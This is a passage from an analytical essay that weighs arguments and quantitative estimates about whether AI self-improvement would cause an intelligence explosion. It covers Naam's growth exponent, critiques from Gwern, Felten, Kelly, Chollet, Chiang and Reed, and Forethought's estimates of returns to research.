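Naam used the same comparison to argue that the first smarter-than-human AI wouldn't take over the world. He wrote that tens or hundreds of thousands of people would have contributed to it, counting everyone who worked on its chips, down to advances in metallurgy. The AI would not come close to matching all of them combined, but it "may find itself with good job offers". This is a good description of how AI has entered research, as a colleague or assistant inside existing companies. It works less well as an argument about software, because an AI that finds a better way to train models on existing chips needs the metallurgists' past work but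 doesn't need to be better at metallurgy than they are.

### Replies to the comparison with hard problems

Gwern disputes nearly every step of a broader argument than Naam's. In Gwern's reconstruction, the argument is that most tasks that matter belong to classes of problem in which the work grows explosively with the problem's size. Even the best AI could therefore solve only slightly larger problems than people can, so it would gain only slightly larger rewards and have only small effects in the long run.

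One objection is that computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work grows as the problem gets larger, often describes the worst case and assumes that an exact answer is needed. Naam had mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It is notoriously hard, yet programmers have found the shortest route for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Delivery companies don't need the exact shortest route, and someone designing an AI probably doesn't need an exact answer either.

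Engineers can also avoid a hard problem by changing it. A warehouse robot doesn't have to see as well as a person if somebody paints lines on the floor. Gwern answers Naam's example of protein folding with AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins by learning from known shapes instead of simulating every atom.

Naam partly anticipated this. He knew that chemists use approximations, and he warned that an approximation can be wrong, which matters a lot for an AI redesigning itself. But companies can test a new AI before relying on it, so an approximate method that usually works may be good enough.

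These replies remove most of the support that chemistry gave to a high k, but they don't establish a low one. Designing better minds might be hard or easy, regardless of whether the travelling salesman problem is manageable in practice or quantum chemistry is hard. The analogy has very little to do with the exponent, and the growth model works the same way without it.

### Replies that change the growth curve

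Gwern objects that Naam's growth model gives every generation the same resources, whereas a capable AI could acquire more, and companies such as Google and Amazon already controlled millions of processor cores. In the worked example at k = 2, giving every AI generation ten times the computing power raises the ceiling from 4 to 40, if ten times the computing power produces ten times the research.

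Steadily growing resources make a bigger difference. If work carries over between generations and the number of copies grows exponentially, then at k = 2 intelligence eventually grows exponentially at the same rate. This resembles Jones's explanation of steady economic progress, with copies of an AI in place of a growing population. The growth rate is constant, so this isn't a runaway. It becomes one only if the AI's improvements keep raising the growth rate of the number of copies.

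The novelist William Hertling reached a similar conclusion without equations. He agreed with Naam that a hard takeoff was unlikely, but thought that copying AIs would produce a soft one. Only a few hundred or a few thousand people play chess at the highest level, but millions of computers can run a program that beats them all. Hertling expected general AI to spread the same way. If the first one needed 10,000 computers and computing power doubled every 18 months, it would need only 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Alternatively, one AI could run 10,000 times as fast.

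On this account, it takes twenty years to get from one artificial mind to a civilization of them. Hertling thought this would be "very much a singularity" even without an intelligence explosion, because people could not foresee or control what came next. He probably overestimated the delay because he assumed the first AI would take up all the available computers. Today's models need far more computing power to train than to run, so a company can run many copies as soon as training is finished.

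Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Difficulty can grow at the same rate for two programs while one runs hundreds of times as fast as the other, because of better code or specialised chips. In the growth equation, a constant factor changes the pace but not p, so it can't turn a slowing curve into a runaway. It can greatly change how long a takeoff lasts, though, so a critic could be right about the shape of the curve and still be badly wrong about how much time people would have. At k = 1.5, with time measured in years, going from an intelligence of 1 to 1,000 takes about 92 years. If everything happens a hundred times as fast, it takes 11 months.

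Hertling's reason for doubting a hard takeoff was also about pace. He imagined an AI that wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea needs 10 hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else got worse. One after another, the tests take 12,000 hours, or about 1.4 years, and he thought an AI that already needed 10,000 computers couldn't run many tests in parallel. If he is right, testing time limits how short a round can be, whatever the value of k. The argument is weaker if researchers can try most ideas on small models first, since they could then run many small tests at once and keep full-size tests for the best candidates.

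### Can a small advantage lower the exponent?

Gwern argues that small differences in ability often produce large differences in results. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at about 2882. Based on these ratings, Komodo would be expected to win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% each year can become enormously rich.

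He makes a similar argument about brains. Extra neurons seem to bring diminishing returns. A house mouse has about 71 million neurons and a cat 760 million, but a cat isn't obviously eleven times as good at anything. Yet humans, with 86 billion, went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. Gwern adds a parable in which a worm with 302 neurons argues that a thousand neurons could never be worth more than three times the resources.

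What an intelligent system can achieve in the world matters for the growth model, even though it seems unrelated to how hard it is to build a better system. It matters because of how Baumbart defined intelligence. If I means the ability to do AI research, the relevant question is how much more research ability an AI gains from becoming somewhat smarter.

Suppose the effort of building a mind rises with the square of some underlying quality, which we can call cleverness. If research ability rises in proportion to cleverness, k is 2. If research ability also rises with the square of cleverness, then doubling the effort doubles the research ability, and k is 1. If it rises with the cube, k is 2/3 and growth has a vertical asymptote. Making a mind cleverer is equally hard in all three cases, but the outcomes differ because the same gain in cleverness improves research ability by different amounts.

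This result turns Gwern's examples into a serious objection to Naam, though Gwern doesn't derive it himself. Choosing the best of many plausible experiments might be like chess, where slightly better moves lead to far more wins. But winning a competition means being better than an opponent, and research isn't mainly a competition. A slightly faster horse wins the race without running much further in an hour. Large rewards for small advantages in competitions are therefore only weak evidence that slightly smarter researchers make much more progress.

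### Is "no runaway" enough?

Gwern also accuses Naam of attacking a straw man. He says nobody has required an intelligence explosion to reach "escape velocity" and continue forever. Good and Vinge thought it important because it would produce minds above the human level. The process could escape human control even if it eventually stopped.

Gwern's criticism is only partly fair. Naam was responding to Vinge's claim that each generation would arrive sooner than the last, which does require k to be below 1 for at least part of the way. Naam also acknowledged that human-level digital minds would be a very big deal. But Gwern is right that the outcome could be important even without a runaway. Under Naam's formula, an AI that levelled off at four times the research ability of the team that built it would still be the most capable research organisation in its field.

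Neither writer had evidence for a particular value of k. Naam thought a steep rise in difficulty was likely because so many other problems have one, while Gwern showed that the comparison proves little. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) puts the burden of proof on the people who predict an explosion, arguing that their case rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". That seems right for anyone who claims that a runaway will happen, but claiming that one is impossible also requires an assumption about growth. In 2026 Naam returned to the question with measurements, which his 2014 essays lacked.

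### How Naam's other claims have held up

Naam summarised his first essay by saying that "lack of incentives means very little strong AI work is happening". Read as a forecast about companies, this was badly wrong. Some of the best-funded companies in the world now say they aim to build AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. According to Ord, leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI design and build its own successor, which they both hope and fear could radically speed up progress.

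His actual argument was only about sentient AI. He argued that nobody would want a self-driving car with its own opinions that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods or ask for a raise, so companies had no reason to pay for a research project of unknown length to create sentience. He also thought that nobody knew how to create it, and that questions such as whether switching off a sentient machine is murder would scare away investors and slow the research.

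Naam may well have been right about the incentives for building sentient AI. Companies have mostly tried to build useful systems, and sentience wasn't the goal. He predicted demand for an AI secretary that could take complex instructions, carry them out and deal with other people, and said the secretary could be "all artifice". He also expected more software that understands what people want and performs tasks for them. His predictions describe the AI assistants of 2026 quite well, given that he made them in 2014.

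Naam's mistake was to infer "very little work on strong AI" from "no reason to build sentient AI". He pointed out that people had once expected chess, mathematical proof and speech recognition to require sentience, and that none of them did. The same could be true of AI research. An intelligence explosion requires machines that are skilled at designing machines, and Good's argument works whether or not those machines feel anything.

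Hertling replied at the time that governments and companies were already putting billions of dollars into work that could lead to general AI. He also argued that useful systems would need something like opinions. A customer service agent, for example, has to please the customer while controlling costs, so it needs goals and flexible ways of reaching them. Today's AI agents fit this description fairly well, although it's unclear whether having such goals has anything to do with sentience. Hertling also noted that ethical worries like these hadn't stopped people from building nuclear bombs.

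Naam was also wrong about the likely routes. He considered two ways to create a digital mind: designing it in software or copying a human brain. He estimated that a supercomputer able to simulate a whole brain in real time would be on sale by about 2035 to 2040. But the only scanning methods with enough detail destroy the brain, and he expected it to take at least a century to get that detail without cutting the brain up. These dates haven't arrived, but progress in AI hasn't depended on them. Engineers trained large neural networks on text and other data without first working out a theory of how minds work or copying anyone's brain.

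Naam's prediction that there would be no hard takeoff has held for more than twelve years. That is only modest evidence for his reasoning, because for most of that time no AI could do enough AI research to start the loop. Whether the exponent was 0.6 or 2, there would have been no takeoff in 2014, 2018 or 2022, since the exponent makes a visible difference only once AI does a large share of the research.

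## The complexity brake and the claim that intelligence is not one quantity

Naam inferred from problems in chemistry that minds get steeply harder to build. In October 2011, more than two years before his essays, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves had reached a similar conclusion from the history of science. Their article, *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), disputed Kurzweil's date of 2045. They allowed that a Singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their reasoning roughly as follows:

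1. Human-level AI needs better software as well as faster hardware, because running today's programs faster doesn't make them cleverer.
2. The software has to come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from copying a brain, or from building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists have barely begun to understand how people think, and each stage of understanding is harder to reach than the last.
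4. Copying a brain also requires understanding, since a scan shows the parts but not how they behave.
5. Researchers trying to build a mind from scratch were far from succeeding, and their progress wasn't accelerating either.

Allen and Greaves argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called this rising difficulty the "complexity brake". They added that major insights arrive unpredictably and sometimes force scientists to rethink what they had considered settled.

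The claim that breakthroughs are unpredictable is separate from the complexity brake, the claim that progress gets harder. An unpredictable breakthrough could come early as easily as late, so only the brake is a reason to expect delay. AI Impacts also points out that the article doesn't measure how fast brain science or AI was moving or how far it had to go. Without those measures, we can't tell whether researchers will reach the goal by 2045.

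### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he played on. He defended the law of accelerating returns with his comparison of technology to a gas and the argument that engineers change technologies when an old one reaches its limit. His newer argument, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, was about how much there is to understand.

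Allen had claimed that every structure and neural circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil answered that such a brain would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, but the genome supplies only tens of millions. The brain has about 100 trillion connections. If the design takes 50 million bytes, each byte has to account for two million connections, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Learning adds information later, but an AI can learn too.

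This is a good reply to the claim that every circuit is unique. It also suggests that the brake can't tighten forever, because a finite and repetitive design contains only so much to discover. But a short description can still be hard to find. A twenty-character password takes up only twenty bytes, yet it is hard to guess. The genome also describes only a human brain, while an intelligence explosion requires minds better than human ones.

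The two sides disagreed less about copying brains than they seemed to. Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information, and Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* (an "em" is an emulated brain) pointed out this agreement. But Kurzweil also mentioned that much of AI had advanced with little insight into how the brain does similar things.

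### What deep learning does to the argument

Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that the Singularity doesn't require understanding. He expected scanning technology to let people simulate systems they couldn't explain. Scanning hasn't produced a mind, but he was right that engineers could do without a theory of one.

In deep learning, engineers choose the general design of a neural network, the training data and a measure of success. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network scores well, and nobody has to know what any particular number is for. Willison (2018) quotes François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, complaining that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells". Much of the progress since then has come from researchers working in much the same way.

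Allen and Greaves were wrong that powerful software had to wait for a science of cognition, and that claim was the main support for their timetable. The complexity brake slows progress in understanding the brain, so it can't slow down people who can build powerful software without that understanding.

A broader version of the complexity brake is still plausible, in which each further advance in AI research might require more specialised knowledge and more work. Deep learning's progress doesn't refute this, because companies have also put rapidly growing amounts of money, staff and computing power into it. Researchers also lack a good theory that would let them rule out most bad ideas in advance. They rely on rules of thumb and have to test those ideas, which is expensive with large models. Automated researchers would start out with the same rules of thumb, so they would have to run such tests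 too.

### Felten's chess analogy

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputed Good's word "unquestionably". In a January 2018 post for Princeton CITP, he pointed out that the Elo ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, even though computing power grew exponentially over the same period and the algorithms improved at a similar pace.

He then asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess. Suppose a machine's intelligence is the input and its skill at designing other machines rises only with the logarithm of that input:

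dI/dt = c × log I

With base-10 logarithms, c set at 1 per year and a starting intelligence of 10, the machine gains 1 unit per year at first, 2 per year once it reaches 100, and 6 per year at a million. Growing from 10 to 100 takes about 55 years, and from 100 to 1,000 about 340 years. An exponential that started at the same pace would need 23 years for each of these steps. Over long periods, intelligence grows in proportion to T log T, where T is the time elapsed, which is barely faster than linear growth. Felten's result is therefore very close to Naam's for k = 2 in the version where each generation keeps its predecessors' work.

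Elo, which Felten calls the natural measure of chess skill, is a logarithmic scale, as Ord noted. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold each decade. The relevant measure for an intelligence explosion is how much faster a better machine designs the next one. Chess ratings don't measure this, because a stronger chess program doesn't build its successor.

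Felten wrote that we can't know whether machine design resembles chess, though his work in complexity theory made him find it very plausible. He left the burden of proof with people who predict an explosion. His argument is enough to counter Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

Even Kurzweil has described AI in similar terms. Kevin Kelly reports in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each new level of AI takes exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity, "so we can expect to add levels linearly." He was still comfortable with his 2029 date for human-level AI because he thought few levels remained and the inputs were growing exponentially. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an early date for human-level AI. They also don't rule out superhuman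 ability, since chess programs improved steadily and kept improving after they passed the best human players.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, applies the complexity brake to current systems in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He agrees that models are becoming central to building their successors, and he expected at least a year of rapid progress. But he argues that a runaway would require a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each gain is bigger than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. Lambert expects friction to undermine all three conditions, and thinks that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

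Lambert names several kinds of friction. The first is that only a narrow part of research can be automated. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to the people who work with it. The best researchers get many ideas to work together while watching many measures at once. In post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1–3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He has also seen automation oversold. When he was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, people were very excited about AutoML, software that searches for good model designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

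Lambert's second friction is that each additional agent adds less. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and perhaps something from thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The third friction, which Lambert considers minor, is company politics. Executives decide who gets the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to unsupervised AI.

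Whether friction prevents a runaway depends on whether it wastes a growing share of each gain. Suppose each round would double research ability without friction, and friction always wastes 30% of the gain. Each round then multiplies ability by 1.7, and growth is still exponential. For growth to become roughly linear, friction has to waste a larger share in each round. Lambert says that loss and repetition increase as companies add computing power and agents. But his clearest example is the number of tasks a human can invent, and that limit would disappear if AI systems set the tasks. He predicts that the models will soon run into the same problem, but he doesn't show why.

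Lambert's worry about narrow targets is harder to dismiss. One reader of the essay replied that models will generate their own training data in mathematics, then in coding and physics. This resembles Patel's claim that a computer can check most AI research. Both arguments depend on having the right thing to check. Lambert expects AI to take over engineering and then routine model research, including some choices about architecture, but he thinks this supercharged tinkering may not produce the next new approach.

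The historical evidence for the complexity brake is weaker. Lambert quotes a claim that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have fallen since. Patent numbers depend on laws and business habits as well as inventiveness, so they are a rough guide to how hard discovery has become.

### Kelly: intelligence has no single scale

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but they are dim in other ways. He also thinks minds face the same trade-offs as other engineered things, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised minds at each task. He notes that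 machines as a group have long been stronger and faster than people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Minds can sometimes be compared without a common scale of intelligence. If one student gets better marks than another in every subject, we can call her the better student without deciding how much each subject counts. Some pairs of minds may be impossible to rank, but an AI that equalled or beat people at every kind of thinking would clearly be smarter. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a measure of the ability to do AI research, such as how long a system takes to achieve a given improvement. That ability could rise even if it draws on many kinds of thinking. A group of specialised systems could also do the research together, without any one of them being able to do all of it.

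Recent AI also counts against Kelly's trade-off claim. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* says it is difficult to see how today's AI is not already "general", a word that people needed only because earlier systems did a single task, such as reading handwriting. A single language model can now write software, translate and work on mathematical proofs. Kelly was more accurate about unevenness, since these models still fail at some things that people find easy.

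Two of his other arguments do concern speed. One is that intelligence probably has limits, and he asks why humans couldn't already be at the maximum. Humans are clearly not at the maximum in chess, and he accepts that machines exceed us in particular kinds of thinking, so his question is really whether anything could exceed us in most of them.

Kevin Kelly also argues against "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. No mind could work out how cells age just by reading every paper, because nobody has done the necessary experiments yet. This is a strong reason to expect medicine to advance more slowly than thought, even after an intelligence explosion. It applies less to AI research, where the experiments run on computers, though they still take time and chips.

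### Chollet: minds need a world

Chollet, who built the widely used deep learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment and culture, so nobody can make a "brain in a jar" arbitrarily clever on its own. In *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (Windows on Theory, 2017), the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of the essay but not with its title. Yudkowsky answered Chollet's points one by one in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

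Chollet's most abstract argument is that general intelligence does not exist because, by the "no free lunch" theorem, no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes universes without patterns, whereas our universe has them.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal only for a coin with that bias. A second method, Laplace's rule, uses the results so far. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails the chance is 151/227, or about two thirds. Laplace's rule soon does well on any coin, but it misses patterns in the order of the tosses. If the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads for every toss, while a person notices the repetition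 and predicts nearly every toss correctly. The person is more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed guess. Yudkowsky ranks an idealised method called Solomonoff induction above people, because it would learn any pattern that a short computer program can generate. No real computer could run it, but it shows that a method more general than human intelligence is logically possible. This ordering also partly answers Kelly's complaint, because it ranks minds by the range of environments they can handle.

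Chollet gives more concrete examples from biology: a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up without human contact never fully acquire language. Yudkowsky thought that people at a control panel could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly planes. Human babies have nearly always grown up among other people, so human brains didn't have to evolve what culture reliably supplies. The case of the isolated children is therefore evidence about human brains rather than about all possible minds.

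Yudkowsky's best evidence comes from the game of Go. The program AlphaGo started from a huge collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero became far better than any human after three days of playing against itself, without using any of the knowledge of the game that people had accumulated over centuries.

But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, and a computer can play it at enormous speed. Human civilization also taught itself, as Yudkowsky says, but that took thousands of years in the real world. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that an AI can do without human culture where a perfect simulation exists, and much weaker evidence about medicine or politics. Chollet's point is also a weak argument against AI reaching the human level, since language models learn from culture's written record. It matters more for anything that nobody has written down yet.

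### Chiang: why can't clever people make others cleverer?

In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves* (2021), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang asks why, if intelligence can produce more intelligence, clever people haven't found a way to make others cleverer. He writes that believers in an intelligence explosion seem to assume there are "intelligence knobs" that a smart enough mind could find and turn. The usual candidate is speed, but Chiang doubts that it would work. He compares an AI as able as an average programmer, running a hundred times as fast for a year, to an average person locked in a room for a century.

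*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly observes that teachers learn from other teachers, but this hasn't produced a spiral of ever better education. The essay also gives an example of how a real feedback loop can be too weak to matter. A factory that spends $10 million a year on production pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the investment takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, and no explosion of research follows.

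The best answer to Chiang is Yudkowsky's point that people can't enlarge their own brains, whereas an AI's design can be changed. Developers have already found some ways to improve AI. Lambert mentions making models much larger, which led to GPT-4 in 2023, and giving them more time to reason before answering, which by 2025 had made them far better at mathematics and coding. Speed may also be more useful than Chiang suggests. A century of working time wouldn't by itself turn an average programmer into a genius, but if most AI research is ordinary engineering, as Clark thinks, a company would still welcome a century of it every year. Chiang's puzzle remains a fair challenge to anyone who expects each new method to be easier to find than the last, because people found the existing methods, and pushing those further costs more each time.

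### Reed's Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly lead to a superintelligence good at everything. He accepts that this automation may come soon and could make AI capabilities as a whole appear to soar. The title refers to Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to score higher and higher without becoming equally capable outside it.

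Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, which is why one could beat law graduates in the bar exam while still losing at tic-tac-toe. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, has described each one as a week's work by an engineer to fix a single weakness in a leading model. Reed asks why this piecemeal process should suddenly end once AI does the research.

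Reed argues that for most jobs, the material to practise on doesn't exist. The internet contains a huge amount of code, but for other work, such as raising money or negotiating, it mostly contains commentary and advice. Claude writes persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. The usual reply is that future AI will learn far more from each example, but this doesn't help if there are no examples.

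Reed also doubts that companies can simulate the missing experience, for two reasons. First, an automated researcher can't recognise success at a task it doesn't yet understand. SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, is graded automatically, but the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass. At that rate, a model that scores 80% would fix little more than 40% of the problems acceptably. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. No simulation contains customers' reactions to a product nobody has offered them, a point Reed borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also describes spending weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finding his plans useless after five minutes.

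An AI wouldn't need to practise a profession in the data centre if it could learn one on the job within days of leaving. Reed replies that its designers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method was best. Patel thinks unfamiliar video games and similar tests would be good enough. This is probably the most important disagreement. Human evolution gives Patel's view some support, because natural selection shaped our brains without any exposure to aircraft or quantum mechanics, and we learned to handle both. Reed could answer that our ancestors' lives were far more varied than any set of tests.

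AI companies can also release each new model and learn from how people use it, so the need for real experience might slow general progress without making it slow by ordinary standards. Reed agrees that superintelligence is possible and thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in fifty years. He also warns that his claims are "bombastic".

### Which objections predict slower progress?

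Reed's argument leaves the feedback loop in AI research largely intact. He treats coding as an exception to the shortage of practice because AI companies use their own coding tools and can see whether they work. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad makes the same distinction between research and everything else, accusing Chalmers of conflating the capacity to design systems with intelligence.

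Kelly's claim that intelligence has no single scale and Chollet's use of the no free lunch theorem don't imply anything about how fast AI will progress. Someone could accept both and still expect automated researchers to make a decade of progress in a year. The other arguments do lead to predictions, but about different things.

| Objection | Progress in AI research | Progress in other fields |
|---|---|---|
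| Complexity brake (Allen and Greaves) | Slows as knowledge becomes more specialised | Slows in the same way |
| Chess-like returns (Felten) | Barely faster than a straight line | Large gains in computing bring modest benefits |
| Growing friction (Lambert) | Rapid for a year or more, then roughly linear | Large changes to jobs, but no fast takeoff |
| No single scale (Kelly) | No prediction | No prediction |
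| "Thinkism" (Kelly) | Little delay beyond the time that computer experiments take | Waits for physical experiments |
| No free lunch (Chollet) | No prediction | No prediction |
| Dependence on environment and culture (Chollet) | No runaway by an isolated system | Limited by what the surroundings can teach |
| Missing knobs (Chiang) | Self-improvement may never get going | No separate prediction |
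| Missing practice (Reed) | Can be very fast | Waits for AI to gain real experience |

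## How fast AI research gets harder: the estimates

Allen and Lambert expect AI research to get harder as it advances, and so do most people who predict an intelligence explosion. The two sides disagree about whether the difficulty rises faster than the ability of the AI systems doing the research. Since 2025 several groups have tried to measure this, and they have drawn different conclusions from fairly similar facts.

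### Returns to research

Eth and Davidson explain the race with a toy model in their 2025 paper for Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows.

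Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings slow down only if each one takes more than twice as much research as the last.

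The returns to research, r, are the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort spent so far. If each doubling of the software takes three times as much work as the one before, r is about 0.63. If it takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. An improvement that makes each AI researcher better, rather than able to run on less compute, counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would.

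Since r is 1/k when both use the same units, the square law in Naam's 2014 example corresponds to an r of 0.5.

### What r implies about timing

Once AI does all the research, r determines how the pace changes. Each doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, and twice as much research capacity is available to do it. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

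times as long as the last. The table applies this formula to a first doubling of six months, with r constant throughout. These times are plain arithmetic and not anyone's forecast.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All later doublings finish by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years | Never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years | Never |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5 years | Never |
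| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months | Month 55 |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 29 months | Month 33 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 months | Month 20.5 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 14.7 months | Month 14.8 |

Errors in r matter much more below 1 than above it. A thousandfold improvement takes about 22 years longer if r is 0.7 instead of 1, but only about two and a half years less if r is 1.4. The difference would also be hard to detect early on. The first two doublings take 14 months at an r of 0.7 and 11 months at an r of 1.4, and measurements of AI progress are rough enough that people could easily miss a three-month difference.

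The length of the first doubling matters too, because every time in the table scales with it. Forethought estimates that AI efficiency currently doubles about every six months and that a large automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. An r below 1 would rule out a runaway, but at 0.7 the software would still improve about thirtyfold within ten months. Eth and Davidson think that might be comparable to a year's improvement in today's leading systems, including the gains from more and better chips. It would also happen when AI could already do all AI research.

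### Forethought's case that r is above 1

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software improves with how fast human research effort grows. The best-documented case is image recognition. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field as a measure of research effort, it estimated r at 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. An r of 1.4 means that total research effort doubled roughly every thirteen months while efficiency doubled every nine.

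Forethought also lists Epoch's central estimates for four other areas:

| Area | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding inputs that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |

The paper also gives a very rough figure for algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which implies an r of around 4. But few programmers do research on algorithms, and Eth and Davidson tell readers not to rely on this number.

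They then make three adjustments. Better training algorithms combine with other gains, such as faster ways to run a finished model and software that lets it use tools, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. Applying these two adjustments to the measured values gives a best guess of about 1 to 4. The third adjustment lowers that range to about 0.5 to 2, because the data all come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, and returns would probably be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

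The measurements alone make an r above 1 more likely than not, but each adjustment is about as large as the margin in dispute and rests mostly on judgment. Half of the final range, measured in doublings, lies below 1. These estimates are a fair reason to take an explosion seriously, but they don't justify much confidence in one. Davidson and his colleagues gave the software loop only about an even chance of accelerating by itself.

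Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall eventually. At the physical limit of what a given set of chips can do, more research would not help, so r would be zero. They see no reason why this limit should lie just above human ability. If r falls gradually as software improves, then the sooner companies automate research, the more likely r is to still be above 1 when they do. An early takeoff is therefore more likely to be fast than a late one.

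### Ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1

Sceptics often cite work by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, who found that ideas are getting harder to find in nearly every area they studied. In their best-known example, cited by EIG, an American economic policy group, keeping Moore's Law going takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971.

This still corresponds to a high r, which favors a runaway. Over about four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly twenty times while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing twenty by four gives an r of around 5. Forethought reports estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though it warns that both may be too high. The chip industry still didn't run away because, as with Intel, better chips didn't make the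 engineers faster.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas applied the same kind of analysis to AI in autumn 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports their finding that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

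Their result rules out the easiest path to an explosion, in which discoveries don't get harder and any growth in research capacity speeds up progress. But rising difficulty doesn't by itself put r below 1. At an r of 2, each doubling of the software takes 41% more research than the last, and progress still accelerates. The research required would have to more than double each time for the loop to slow down. Smith describes the dispute as a race between the rising difficulty of new ideas and AI's growing skill at discovering them, but evidence about difficulty covers only the first.

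### How strong is the loop now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to answer both halves of the question together. They follow a small improvement around the loop and ask how much further improvement it produces. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output that results from a 1% change in an input.

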